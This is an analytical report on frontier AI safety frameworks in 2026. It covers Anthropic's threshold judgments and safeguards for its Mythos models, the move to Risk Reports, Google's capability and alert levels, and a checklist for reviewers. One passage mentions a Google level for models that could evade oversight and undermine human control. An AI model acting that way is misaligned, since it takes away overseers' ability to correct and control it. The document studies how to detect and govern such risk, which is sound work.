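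Later that month, OpenAI proposed a stricter burden of proof for training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from trial and error. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous. If developers adopted this rule, they would have to pause training when the evidence was missing.

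### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2

In June 2026, Anthropic added safeguards for Claude Mythos 5 even though it judged that the model did not cross the higher threshold, for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had reworded that threshold two weeks earlier, and it called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

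Anthropic released the model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5, the public version, added classifiers for biology and chemistry to the existing ones, and switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 when the classifiers detected a restricted topic.

This decision was reasonable under the rule above, because when a model seems to be below the threshold but isn't clearly so, the chance that it is above can easily exceed 5 per cent. But the threshold didn't determine the outcome, so outsiders couldn't have predicted which safeguards Anthropic would add. If it had added none, they couldn't have objected that it had broken a commitment.

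Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that the precaution caused a switch to Opus 4.8 for a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions". In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was also below the novel-weapons threshold, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards.

It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which participants worked on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements:

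- Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it.
- No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how original a small variation on existing work was.

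If a working day is eight hours, participants had two days to do work that would otherwise have taken 15, so the model made them about 7.5 times as fast. With the same time limit, the speedup for Opus 5.5 would be 4.2 times. These estimates suggest a large relative improvement, but the feasibility scores suggest the work was still poor in absolute terms. Anthropic's verdict is reasonable if feasibility limits a real team, because producing an unworkable plan faster doesn't help much.

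Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants to know what higher score would have changed it. His request is fair, because if a feasibility score of 3 is low enough to clear the model, Anthropic should be able to say whether 5 or 7 would also be low enough. He also doubts that this approach would detect a sudden jump in advance.

An error about the level would matter less for Fable, the public version, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as keeping strong biology and cyber safeguards. It would matter more for Mythos, which organisations can access through verification programmes, because its safety depends heavily on whether Anthropic can tell legitimate applicants from dangerous ones.

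### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity". When it introduced its new policy in February 2026, it said that thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.

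This undermined one purpose of the thresholds. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed one to persuade governments and other companies to act. A company that can't rule out that its model has crossed a threshold can justify its own precautions, but it has a weak case for imposing burdens on everyone else.

Anthropic also expected the safeguards for later thresholds to be much harder to put in place. It cited a RAND report that describes the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". Under the old policy, an ambiguous finding could therefore have triggered requirements that no company could meet alone.

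The new policy relies more on argument. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining what its models can do, how they could cause harm, how its safeguards address those harms and how much risk remains. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a version of the report with few or no redactions. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as binding.

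Defenders of the change argue that severe automatic consequences distort risk assessment. If finding a model above a threshold would force a company to stop work for years, everyone involved has a reason to find it below. Evaluators can be more candid in a report that only describes the risk. The report can also cover safeguards and dangers that nobody anticipated when writing the threshold, and the company can direct its effort to whatever reduces risk most.

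Critics reply that the earlier policy mattered because its consequences were automatic. Many people had understood it as a promise to pause if the danger became too great, and some had relied on it. A company that can wait until it sees the results to decide how to respond hasn't committed itself to much. A Risk Report may be honest and thorough, but the new policy doesn't force the company to act on it, and another company could adopt the same policy and publish a perfunctory report.

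Anthropic's experience partly supports the critics. The company credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, which it needed in order to comply. The requirement worked even though Anthropic never established that Opus 4 was above the threshold. But it worked partly because the safeguards were achievable, so the case also supports the defenders' point about unachievable requirements.

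The argument about distorted incentives is strongest against tying extreme consequences to an ambiguous finding, and much weaker against deciding in advance which tests to run, which results would count and which practical safeguards would follow. Anthropic could have kept those advance commitments for Mythos 5.2 and still used a Risk Report to cover whatever they left out.

Reports that rest on argument also need someone who can check the argument. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a related dilemma for governments, which may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they act too late. California's SB 53 responds to this dilemma by letting companies design their own risk management, while requiring them to disclose evidence and giving public bodies the power to verify it.

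### Intermediate levels

Developers can also make any single verdict matter less by adding levels below the main threshold. In April 2026, Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels. An update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. The biological level covers the same attackers as Google's main threshold, but applies when the harm could be "significant but not severe". A model that reaches this level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but a safety case is required only at the main threshold.

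This level lowers the severity of harm that triggers a response, but not the amount of evidence needed. Evaluators could be just as unsure whether a model poses a "material risk" of significant harm as they were about severe harm. Another of Google's new levels deals with uncertainty more directly by including the burden of proof in its definition. It covers models that can understand their situation and avoid oversight, and it applies when Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control.

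Google also uses alert thresholds, which are meant to warn that a model could reach a main threshold before the next full assessment. Suppose the main threshold corresponds to a score of 80, models gain 3 points a month and Google assesses them every four months. The alert should then be at 68 or lower. If models gained 6 points a month, it would have to be at 56 or lower. Google adjusts the alert or tests more often when progress speeds up. It may also raise the alert if a model sets it off but still seems far from the main threshold. That avoids repeated false alarms, but a company that keeps raising its alerts might not be warned in time.

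A proposal prompted by the Mythos 5 decision would add warning levels between Anthropic's two thresholds for biological weapons. Each level would concern one obstacle, such as a lack of knowledge or practical skill, and would depend on something evaluators can measure, such as how much time a model saves or how often people must correct it. The developer would commit in advance to safeguards for each level. Partial evidence would then count towards stronger safeguards, whereas now a developer can cite one missing stage as a reason to do nothing.

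The Mythos 5.2 exercise shows how this might work. If the warning level were set at completing ten working days of work within 16 hours, Opus 5.5 would be below it at 8.4 days and Mythos 5.2 above it at 15. Someone would still have to justify the figure of ten, and adding levels leads to more false alarms. Warning levels are therefore best suited to safeguards that take little effort or are easy to reverse, such as further testing or temporary limits on access.

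### A checklist for an outside reviewer

Someone who wants to check a developer's verdict can ask six questions:

- What was the comparison condition? In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, graders estimated how long the work would take without that model. A reviewer should find out whether they imagined people using older AI models or none, and whether any control group attempted the same work.
- What is the anchor? The result for Opus 5.5 shows how much the newer model has improved, but helps to establish its level only if someone has studied Opus 5.5 directly.
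- What was the cut-off, and where did it come from? The developer should be able to name a result that would have changed its verdict, show that it chose the figure before seeing the results, and explain the reasoning behind it.
- How uncertain is the verdict? "Below the threshold" may mean that evaluators ruled it out or only that they couldn't show the model was above it. The developer should estimate the probability that the model has crossed, and say how high that would have to be before it added safeguards.
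- Did any rule change? The August 2026 Risk Report from Anthropic lists new wording for two thresholds, as well as changes to governance and review. A reviewer can ask what the verdict would have been under the old rules.
- Who decided, and who could have overruled them? At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which leaves a reviewer to find out who that is. It is also worth asking whether anyone involved disagreed, and whether any outsider saw the full evidence.
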